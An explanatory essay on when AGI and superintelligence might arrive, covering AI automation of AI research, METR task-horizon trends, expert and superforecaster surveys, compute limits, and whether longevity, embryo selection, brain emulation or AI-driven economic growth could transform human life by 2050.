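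By their own figures, AI developers are quickly handing over work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff who wrote their own code until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and now use agents that write and edit whole files. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour. By Anthropic's own rating, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August.

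None of these figures measures the speed of research. If writing code takes half the time on a project, and waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next take the other half, then making coding instant would only double the project's speed. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to infer the speed-up in research from Anthropic's rising output of code. He warned that some of his colleagues disagreed with both his assumptions and his conclusion.

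METR (2026) also judged that the evidence did not adequately support the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The staff survey was small and its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions poorly. But METR's criticism doesn't favour slow progress, because it also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI could do all of the research.

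A better measure is how fast the models improve. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal use of AI probably contributed. This is not proof of a self-sustaining loop of AI improving AI, because computing power and staff were growing too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to distinguish fast progress from such a loop. In the model, productive researchers can make fast progress without any self-amplification. A loop can also start to amplify itself before anyone notices an acceleration, and later stop because research has become harder.

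A shortage of chips could stop a spurt in AI progress, because researchers have to test their ideas on them. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments. AI may also improve only some parts of the development process. If two steps each use half of the computing power and AI almost eliminates what one of them needs, efficiency only about doubles and the spurt ends.

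The acceleration could also be limited to some kinds of work. Computers can quickly check a proof or test whether a program runs faster, so AI can train on such tasks without much human help, while judging a business strategy or a new drug takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues think runaway improvement in easily checked work is more likely in the near term than runaway improvement in all kinds of work. Machines could then be superhuman at mathematics and software without being superintelligent in the full sense.

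The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting put the chance at 20 percent, and superforecasters put it at 8 percent. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18 percent if they assumed that AI could outdo human researchers on month-long projects.

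### Earlier predictions

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the same year Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Neither prediction came true. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023, but Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

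In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI, the oldest from 1950, and found that more than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Experts' timelines were much like those of non-experts and those in forecasts that had already failed.

A forecast made at the end of 2026 that AGI is 15 to 25 years away would place it between 2041 and 2051. Bostrom called two decades a sweet spot for predictions of radical change, so a forecast of AGI around 2050 deserves some suspicion. The failure of earlier forecasts shows that forecasters could not predict when AGI would arrive. It doesn't show whether AGI is close, because a correct forecast would also come after a run of failed ones.

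In the largest series of surveys, the predicted arrival date of AI has moved 19 years earlier since 2016. Recent forecasts therefore no longer fit the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, which would require the date to move one year later every year.

In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) report a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups of experts when machines would reach human level and how soon superintelligence would follow. The typical respondent gave even odds that by 2040 to 2050 machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of that point and a 75 percent chance within thirty. If machines reached human level in 2040, these estimates would leave a good chance that superintelligence still didn't exist in 2050. The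 poll predates modern language models, and few respondents could have had today's automated research in mind.

Company leaders tend to give the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, as saying in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Both men run companies that raise money on such expectations, but they also see AI systems before release.

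### Current forecasts

Published forecasts use such different definitions that their dates mean little without them.

| Who, and when they answered | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
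| Superforecasters, same survey | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 50% by 2042 |
| Same researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and does well on exams and programming problems | Median October 2032 |
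| AI Futures Project, 2026 scenario | Superintelligence | 2030, unless governments act to delay it |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. The median of 2050 is easy to misread as an even chance of AGI by 2050. It applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave 80 percent. The chance by 2050 is therefore about

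0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40 percent. The same method gives about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, using the quartiles from the survey.

This 40 percent combines the median answers to two separate questions, so it is not any actual person's forecast. The invented forecasters below show how far off it can be.

| Forecaster | AGI before 2100 | Median year if it comes | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
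| Ana | 95% | 2035 | 67% |
| Ben | 80% | 2070 | 20% |
| Cleo | 50% | 2050 | 25% |
| Median of the column | 80% | 2050 | 25% |

Interpolating between the medians gives a 40 percent chance, but the middle panellist's estimate is 25 percent. With other answers, the interpolated figure could be too low instead. Finding the panel's actual median for 2050 requires each panellist's own probability for that year.

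The question also concerned whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after it does. A footnote sets a higher bar than the 90th percentile, describing the milestone as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The 40 percent is best read as somewhere around a third to a half. It is also roughly a ceiling on the probability the same panel would give to superintelligence by 2050, since a machine far better than the best humans would normally meet the AGI milestone too.

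The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 percent that it would rank with agriculture and 11 percent that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers, having raised their estimates more than the experts did over nine months.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that writes detailed scenarios, gives much earlier dates but has revised them several times. When it published its scenario for 2027, the lead author's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was still his single most likely year, and that readers could treat the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than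 its previous model had. By November 2026 the group had published an update titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. These changes matter a great deal to anyone planning for 2030, but all the dates fall long before 2050.

The scenario in the table comes from *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence for ten years. The AI Futures Project recommends this delay rather than predicting it. The arrival date of superintelligence depends partly on what people decide to allow.

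The blogger Scott Alexander is one of the few people to publish a range of dates for AGI with a clear definition. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. His main reason is the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish. He thinks AGI could arrive later because computing power may run short, AI may still lack abilities such as long-term memory, or he may be wrong about everything.

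A newer poll has the widest spread of answers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent within three to five. Yet 52 percent said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least one in six must believe that breakthrough has already happened or expect it within five years. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but researchers who look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI exists probably define the term differently.

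### Tasks and occupations

The AI Impacts surveys are the best evidence of how much question wording matters, because the group has asked thousands of researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the largest round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

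| Survey round | 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance that machines can fully automate every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could probably do every occupation too. The predicted dates for these two milestones should therefore be close together, but in 2024 they were 56 years apart, and AI Impacts does not know exactly why. People asked about occupations may picture particular jobs, such as surgeon or priest, and think of reasons why a machine would not replace the person, while people asked about tasks may think of tests that machines keep passing.

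Researchers' forecasts for 2050 depend on whether they are asked about tasks or occupations. They consider it more likely than not that machines will outdo humans at every task by then, but less likely than not that machines will be able to do every job. A reader who has seen only one of these results will misjudge how confident researchers are.

Both dates have moved earlier in each round, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the dates. In 2016 the date for tasks was 2061, almost the same as in 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by less in the next revision. The 12-year shift suggests that many researchers had not expected such a system so soon.

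Only about 10 percent of those invited to the latest round replied, and 1,580 answers remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to. The answers were 21 months old when published, so they predate the rapid handover of coding to AI in 2025 and 2026. Respondents today would probably give earlier dates, though nobody can say how much earlier.

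### What the measurements show

METR's best-known measurement is the task horizon, the longest task an AI system can complete with a given chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute had just asked its panel about this number. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the median superforecaster 3.5. One model had almost reached those forecasts, at 3.1 hours, with more than seven months to go. Experts gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than six months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months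 or so. The experts were therefore expecting either a sharp slowdown or something odd about the measurement.

METR's results may not apply to much office work. Its tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and an automatic way of checking the result, and much office work has neither. Failing one job in five would also be unacceptable in many occupations. At 50 percent success the same model could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, but METR regards its current tasks as too short to measure anything longer reliably.

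For 2050, though, the exact pace hardly matters. A working year is about 2,000 hours, seven doublings beyond 16 hours. AI would reach that point in 2028 if each doubling took four months, and in 2033 if each took a year. A slightly slower trend than reported therefore wouldn't keep AI from doing a year's work by 2050. The trend would have to stop, or success on METR's tasks would have to be weak evidence of ability at other work.

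*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on a much wider range of work. The study drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of job tasks, and experienced workers judged AI's attempts over 60,000 times. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in spring 2024 to over 70 percent in summer 2025. AI improved steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few of them. If the trend continues, by 2030 models will complete most such tasks to a barely acceptable standard 88 to 97 percent of the time.

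This is evidence against the idea that METR's trend applies only to software. However, the evidence excludes physical work, and "barely acceptable" is a low bar. We also cannot infer from the steady pace what will happen once AI does most AI research, because that had not happened during the period studied.

### The case for slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, and they think the later stages limit how fast AI affects society. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around them. They argue that people will and should adopt AI slowly where mistakes can cause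 serious harm, as in medicine. They expect AI's largest effects to unfold over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" also questions whether superintelligence is a useful idea. It focuses on power, the ability to change the world, which people already gain by using tools. The fair comparison for an AI system is therefore a human expert with good software. In many fields, both may be limited by the world rather than by their intelligence, just as more intelligence does little to help predict a coin toss.

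The evidence that adoption is slow is strong, and many people who expect AGI soon accept it. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander separately estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, giving a 25 percent chance that it takes less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it takes less than ten. Adoption of personal computers took about twenty years. If AGI arrived in 2042 and adoption took ten years, offices in 2050 might still employ many of the people they employ now.

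The slow adoption of past technologies is weaker evidence about a machine that could do the work of adoption itself, such as rewriting a company's software or training its staff. A 2025 prediction that change would take decades is still consistent with very large change by 2050.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's leading systems, cannot lead to human-level intelligence. In his view, they learn from text without acquiring a reliable picture of how the physical world works, so they can't plan as well as an animal can. If he is right, METR's trend will flatten before it reaches general ability. But LeCun is working on an alternative design and thinks machines will reach human level one day. His objection therefore matters a great deal for forecasts of 2030, but it matters for 2050 only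 if the alternative takes more than two decades to find.

The supply of power and chips sets a firmer limit. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that pace continued until 2050, the stock would grow about 700 billion times larger. Chips will get more efficient, but nobody could manufacture or power that many, so growth must slow well before then. Politics may slow it sooner. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

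Slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress in two ways, since companies use it both to train models and to test ideas. Over two decades, however, even slower growth adds up. If computing power grew by 40 percent a year instead of more than tripling, it would be over 800 times as large after 20 years. AI could therefore still advance a great deal before 2050 even if AGI does not arrive by about 2030, although people debating AI safety often assume that missing that date would mean a long wait.

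### Evidence that would separate the views

A shortage of computing power, which Alexander expects to begin around 2028, would be the most informative test of whether AI can sustain its own improvement. If AI kept improving just as fast despite the shortage, researchers would have good evidence that it can. If progress slowed along with the supply of chips, Good's intelligence explosion would look unlikely until someone found a way around the shortage.

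Companies could provide some of the evidence sooner. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and how much computing power each training run takes. The most useful number would come from an experiment that randomly gives some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, then compares how much they discover. A gain well above 15 percent for each point on the capabilities index would suggest that an acceleration had begun. This result would be more convincing than a staff survey because it would not depend on people's impressions of their own speed.

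If language models learned unfamiliar jobs from a few weeks of experience, as new employees do, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's view. His view would gain support if they kept improving on tests but still needed new training data for each new kind of work. The important evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view will come from workplaces rather than laboratories. If AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard for AGI and employers still take ten years to reorganise around it, they will have been right about the pace of change even though AGI came early. Their comparison with electricity will have been wrong if companies run mainly by AI start to displace ordinary ones within two or three years.

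## Ways the human condition could change fundamentally

If people survived the arrival of superintelligence, it would probably transform their lives. Other developments could also change lifespans, mental abilities and wealth, and some of these need no advance in AI. Bostrom called a society posthuman if it met at least one of six criteria. He didn't say when any of them might be met, but present technology is much further from meeting some than others.

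| Bostrom's criterion | Possible by 2050 without superintelligence? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 trillion people | No | Population would have to grow by 22 percent a year, and it now grows by less than 1 percent |
| Life expectancy above 500 years | Barely conceivable | Doctors would have to stop ageing itself |
| A large fraction of people with mental abilities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum | No | No known treatment comes close, and most adults of 2050 are already alive |
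| Near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time | Conceivable | Billions of people would have to live mostly in virtual reality |
| Psychological suffering becomes rare | Conceivable | It would take a safe and very effective treatment that nobody has found |
| Any other change of similar magnitude | Conceivable | It depends on what counts as similar |

A superintelligence might make all six changes possible if it arrived early enough for people to build and adopt what it designed. Even then, the population could reach a trillion by 2050 only if almost all of those people were digital minds.

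Without superintelligence, the criteria on sensory input and suffering both look unlikely to be met, though they are the easiest to imagine being met because adults could adopt a new headset or drug within a few years. Today's headsets control what people see and hear but hardly affect touch, taste or smell, and few owners want to wear them all day. Existing antidepressants help many patients only modestly, and much suffering comes from grief, poverty or war rather than illness.

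### Longer life

Bostrom estimated that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would have a life expectancy of about a thousand years. In the United States about one 20-year-old in a thousand dies each year, mostly from accidents, suicide and violence. If the risk of dying stays constant with age, the average remaining life is one divided by the annual risk, which here is 1/0.001, or 1,000 years. Half of people at that rate would die within about 690 years, and 37 percent would live past 1,000.

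A life expectancy of 500 years would require the yearly risk of death to stay at about 1 in 500. Western Europeans in their late forties face roughly that risk now, but by age 90 the risk is about 1 in 7.

Treating diseases one at a time cannot close that gap. Among adults, the death rate doubles about every eight years. Halving it at every age would therefore give people about the same risk of dying as those eight years younger have now, and add about eight years to life expectancy. Even a thousandfold cut, or about ten halvings, would add only around 80 years. To reach 500, medicine would have to stop the death rate from rising with age.

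Demographers calculate life expectancy from the death rates of a single year, as if those rates would never change. If doctors could stop people from ageing by 2045, life expectancy in 2050 could exceed 500 years, although nobody would yet have lived much past 122, the age at which Jeanne Calment, the oldest verified person, died.

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied deaths from 1990 to 2019 in eight of the longest-lived countries, Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy was still rising overall, but more slowly than before. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, an article about the results, reports that deaths were increasingly concentrated between ages 65 and 95. sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* gives the researchers' estimate that at most 15 percent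 of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100.

Olshansky and colleagues concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing. By "radical" they meant a gain of three years per decade, which would add only about seven years by 2050, far less than Bostrom's criterion requires. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted in 1990 that gains would start to slow at the beginning of the twenty-first century. This long-range forecast has been fairly accurate for the countries they studied.

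Researchers using other data also found a slowdown. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports that gains slowed after 2011 in every country studied except Norway. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the best-performing countries, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born from 1939 to 2000, six forecasting methods gave gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year. More than half of the slowdown came from smaller reductions in deaths before age five, which are now so rare in these countries that preventing the rest would add little to average lifespan.

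But the slowdown does not prove that lifespans are close to a biological limit. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. By the end of that period, average gains in life expectancy had fallen to about 55 days a year for men and 35 for women, roughly half their level in the 1990s. In the top tenth of regions, gains fell less, from 90 days a year in the 1990s to 77 in the 2010s for men and from 60 to 44 for women. Much of the slowdown was in regions that were already behind, and it was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many of which better prevention could avoid. If the leading regions keep up their 2010s pace through 2050, men there will gain about five more years and women about three.

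In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, agreed that medicine had not slowed ageing between 1990 and 2019, but pointed out that nobody had put a strategy for doing so into practice. Past death rates therefore can't show whether slowing ageing is possible. A treatment that did so would break the past trend in life expectancy, and forecasters can't rule out such a treatment by extending that trend.

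Animal experiments are the main reason to think such a treatment might exist. Worms, flies and mice live longer when researchers feed them 20 or 30 percent fewer calories. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to the 2025 essay *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. The essay also describes ways to clear out damaged cells and to reset old cells to a younger state, which is called cellular reprogramming. Reprogramming is the most ambitious of these techniques. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, an article co-written by a cancer biologist, doubts that it can work throughout a human body without serious side effects. A cell reset too far can lose its function or become cancerous.

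People already live much longer than worms and mice, so treatments that extend those animals' lives may do less for humans. Human trials are also slow. Mair said a definitive test of a restricted diet would mean following hundreds of people for their whole lives. Researchers can use blood tests and other measures of biological age instead, but they don't yet know how well an improvement in these measures predicts a longer life.

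Some advocates think early success would lead quickly to more. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey, 2004) criticised biologists who reassured the public that medicine could extend life by only about 30 percent. Escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year, so that it no longer falls as they age. In the leading regions of Western Europe, men's life expectancy at birth rose by about a fifth of a year annually in the 2010s, mostly because fewer people died of particular diseases. A drug that slows ageing a little could well exist by 2050, but reaching escape velocity by then would take several major discoveries in quick succession.

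### Genetic selection and editing

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose between embryos by genetic score. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA, adds up the small effects of thousands of variants associated with a trait, and ranks the embryos. Editing changes the DNA itself. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first children from edited embryos, twin girls he had tried to make resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison. More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

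Embryo selection and editing could affect only a small share of adults by 2050, because children take a long time to grow up. Anyone aged 18 or older at the end of 2050 will have been born by the end of 2032, which leaves six years of births from the start of 2027. IVF produces around a million babies a year. If all of them came from selected or edited embryos, the total by the end of 2032 would be 6 million, or less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 7 billion adults in 2050. Even if all parents worldwide used the technology from the start of 2027, it would affect about 780 million adults, or 11 percent.

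Selecting embryos for intelligence would have a small effect on each person. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 11.5 points if the genetic score used to rank them were close to perfect. Real scores are much less accurate. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the same choice would gain about 2.5 points, though the scores have improved since.

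Bostrom's criterion requires far more than the 11.5 IQ points from near-perfect selection, which are less than one standard deviation. If ability follows a bell curve, the most able of 8 billion people is a little over six standard deviations above average. The criterion would therefore require more than eight, which corresponds to an IQ of over 220, far beyond the range of any test.

Larger gains might come from repeated selection in the laboratory. Scientists would make eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combine them into new embryos, select the best and start again. They could in principle fit several generations into a few years, while a natural human generation takes nearly thirty. Biologists have produced working eggs and sperm from stem cells in mice but not in humans, and they know little about what happens when someone inherits an extreme combination of variants that normally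 occur separately. Even if a baby were born this way in 2040, the child would be only ten in 2050.

Doctors can also edit genes in living patients, and regulators have approved such a treatment for sickle-cell disease. This avoids the wait for a new generation. But many genes that affect intelligence do so by shaping the brain as it develops, so editing them in an adult would probably achieve much less than editing them in an embryo.

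### Brain emulation

Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, would meet more of Bostrom's criteria than any other biological technology. An uploaded person would not age and could live in virtual reality. A company could copy a skilled uploaded worker as quickly as a large file, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as people built computers to run them.

Bostrom described three steps for simulating a brain on a computer. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into thin slices and scan them with microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images. Finally, a powerful computer would run a model of the network, using what scientists know about how each type of neuron behaves. With a more detailed scan and a more powerful computer, scientists would need to understand less about how the brain works.

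*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. The model is a simulation because it copies the writer's behaviour without the process that produced it. An emulation would reproduce the causal processes in the writer's brain, so it would have the memory only if the writer did.

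Biologists have come a long way with small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Map of the wiring | Recording of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for several individuals | About half of the neurons at once |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Scanned, with checking under way | Up to about 80 percent of the brain |
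| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, partly checked | About 1 million neurons, slowly |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | About 100 neurons with a single probe |

Over about forty years, the cost of mapping a neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. If costs kept falling at the same average rate until the end of 2050, mapping a human brain would still cost around $400 billion, and probably more, since human neurons are larger and more complicated than those of a fish. The uncompressed images would take up more than 2 zettabytes, enough to fill 2 billion one-terabyte drives.

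AI could make mapping brains much cheaper. People have to correct the mistakes software makes when it traces neurons, and by one estimate that labour accounted for more than 95 percent of the cost of mapping mammal brains with electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI methods have cut key error rates by a factor of ten or more. But they estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would still take 40 to 50 of the most advanced microscopes. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so imaging one in the same time would take more than 100,000.

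Even a perfect map of a brain's connections would leave out much of what an emulation needs. Electron microscopes show which neurons connect, but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strongly those neurons affect one another. In small animals, researchers can record the activity of many neurons and adjust a model until it matches the recordings. They cannot do this for a whole mouse brain, because tissue scatters light and hides the deeper layers. For mammals, they will have to learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

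Biologists published the roundworm's wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, the best models reproduce some of its behaviours, but nobody has shown that any model faithfully emulates the whole animal. This suggests that even if scientists had a map of the human brain by 2040, they might not be able to build a working mind from it by 2050.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large increase in funding could speed up progress considerably. They expect that a successful mouse emulation would attract that funding. But a human emulation by 2050 is very unlikely without AI that does much of the scientific work.

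### Wealth and work

Bostrom's list has no criterion for wealth or employment. An economy where machines do all the work could still qualify as a change of similar magnitude, and is probably the most likely way for a society to become posthuman by 2050.

Economies normally grow slowly, in part because the workforce grows slowly. A company can buy more machines this year, but it takes about twenty years to raise and train a new worker. AI that could replace workers would remove that limit. Suppose equipment able to do one person's job costs $50,000 and earns $25,000 a year after running costs. An owner who reinvested all the earnings could expand the stock of machines by 50 percent a year and double it in less than two years. Some of the machines could do research, which would make later machines cheaper or better.

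The economist Robin Hanson looked for precedents for such an acceleration in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (2000). He fitted a curve to estimates of world output over two million years and found three periods of roughly steady growth, each far faster than the one before.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
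| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times faster |
| A further mode, if the jump were similar | 9 to 16 days | 140 to 250 times faster |

Hanson thought the pattern "weakly" suggested that a new mode might appear within a century. The evidence is weak because the pattern consists of only two jumps and nobody measured output in the Stone Age. The doubling time of 6.3 years for industry also looks too short. It implies growth of almost 12 percent a year, while the world economy has grown by only around 3 percent a year in recent decades. Hanson's model treats the present economy as a mixture of farming and industry that has not yet reached the full industrial rate, but growth has slowed since the 1960s.

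An economy that doubled every two weeks would become about 67 million times larger in a year, so that pace could not last long. Hanson's series is better evidence that the growth rate can change drastically than of what the new rate would be.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion in 2005 by extending trends in computing, communications and biotechnology, and expected a singularity around 2045. Bostrom objected that these were some of the fastest-growing fields, and that economic growth is a fairer measure of technology as a whole. The economy was doubling only about every twenty years, compared with every couple of years for computer chip performance.

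In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones show how automation could raise growth without assuming that history repeats itself. In the simplest version of their model, output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines and buildings) and labour L:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of tasks that machines do. When technology improves, the economy produces more, and people invest part of the extra output in more machines, which raises output again. If technology improves at a rate g, output per person eventually grows at

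g / (1 − α)

Suppose g is 1.3 percent a year. Output per person then grows by about 2 percent a year, close to the historical rate in the United States, if machines do a third of the tasks, and by 13 percent if they do nine-tenths. As the machines' share, α, approaches 1, the formula gives growth without limit because labour no longer limits output.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments and judged a roughly tenfold acceleration in economic growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour. They thought high confidence was unjustified, and were particularly unsure about regulation, physical bottlenecks and how quickly automation would spread.

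Aghion and colleagues also explain the bottleneck objection, which is that if some tasks are essential and hard to automate, spending shifts towards them and they limit growth. Automation has continued for two centuries without making growth explode. Around 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. As farms became more productive, food became cheaper and people spent a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements in farming now add little to the whole economy.

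Suppose an economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and machines take over tasks that employed 80 percent of workers. If all those workers moved to the remaining tasks, output could rise fivefold but no further. A fivefold rise over 20 years would add about 8 percentage points to annual growth, several times the normal rate. The tasks that still need people could therefore keep growth from accelerating forever but allow it to be very fast for a couple of decades.

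Slow adoption matters more for 2050 because it leaves fewer years of fast growth before then. At 30 percent a year, an economy becomes about 50 times larger in 15 years but less than four times larger in five. Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI with electricity, expect organisations to take decades to adapt. Even if organisations adapted quickly, people would still have to build power stations, mines and factories, often after waiting for permits. Because of these delays, growth is much more likely to reach several times the normal rate by 2050 than to resemble Hanson's next mode.

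Faster growth would not necessarily make everyone rich. Bostrom noted that without regulation, large numbers of uploaded workers would sharply reduce wages, and cheap AI workers could do the same. People who owned shares or land might become extremely wealthy, while others depended on government payments. Only people with another source of income could stop working.

### How much change counts as fundamental

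Human life has changed greatly before. Bostrom pointed out that there are at least a thousand times as many people as before farming, and that they live perhaps three times as long as people did in the Stone Age. Most people in 1900 still lived without electricity, a secondary education or vaccines against most diseases. Change has accelerated since then in some areas but not in others.

| | 1900 | 1950 | 2024 |
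|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, United States | 47 | 68 | 79 |
| Life expectancy, world | About 32 | About 46 | 73 |
| World population | 1.6 billion | 2.5 billion | 8.2 billion |
| World income per person (1950 = 1) | About 0.7 | 1 | About 5 |

Americans gained 21 years of life expectancy between 1900 and 1950, but only 11 in the following 74 years. In the first half of the century, many of them also got electric light, running water, cars and refrigerators. An American from 1950 would recognise most of what is in a modern kitchen, but not a smartphone. Worldwide, income and life expectancy rose much more after 1950 than before, mainly because poorer countries began to catch up. A Chinese villager born in 1950 has probably seen more change than an American born in the same year.

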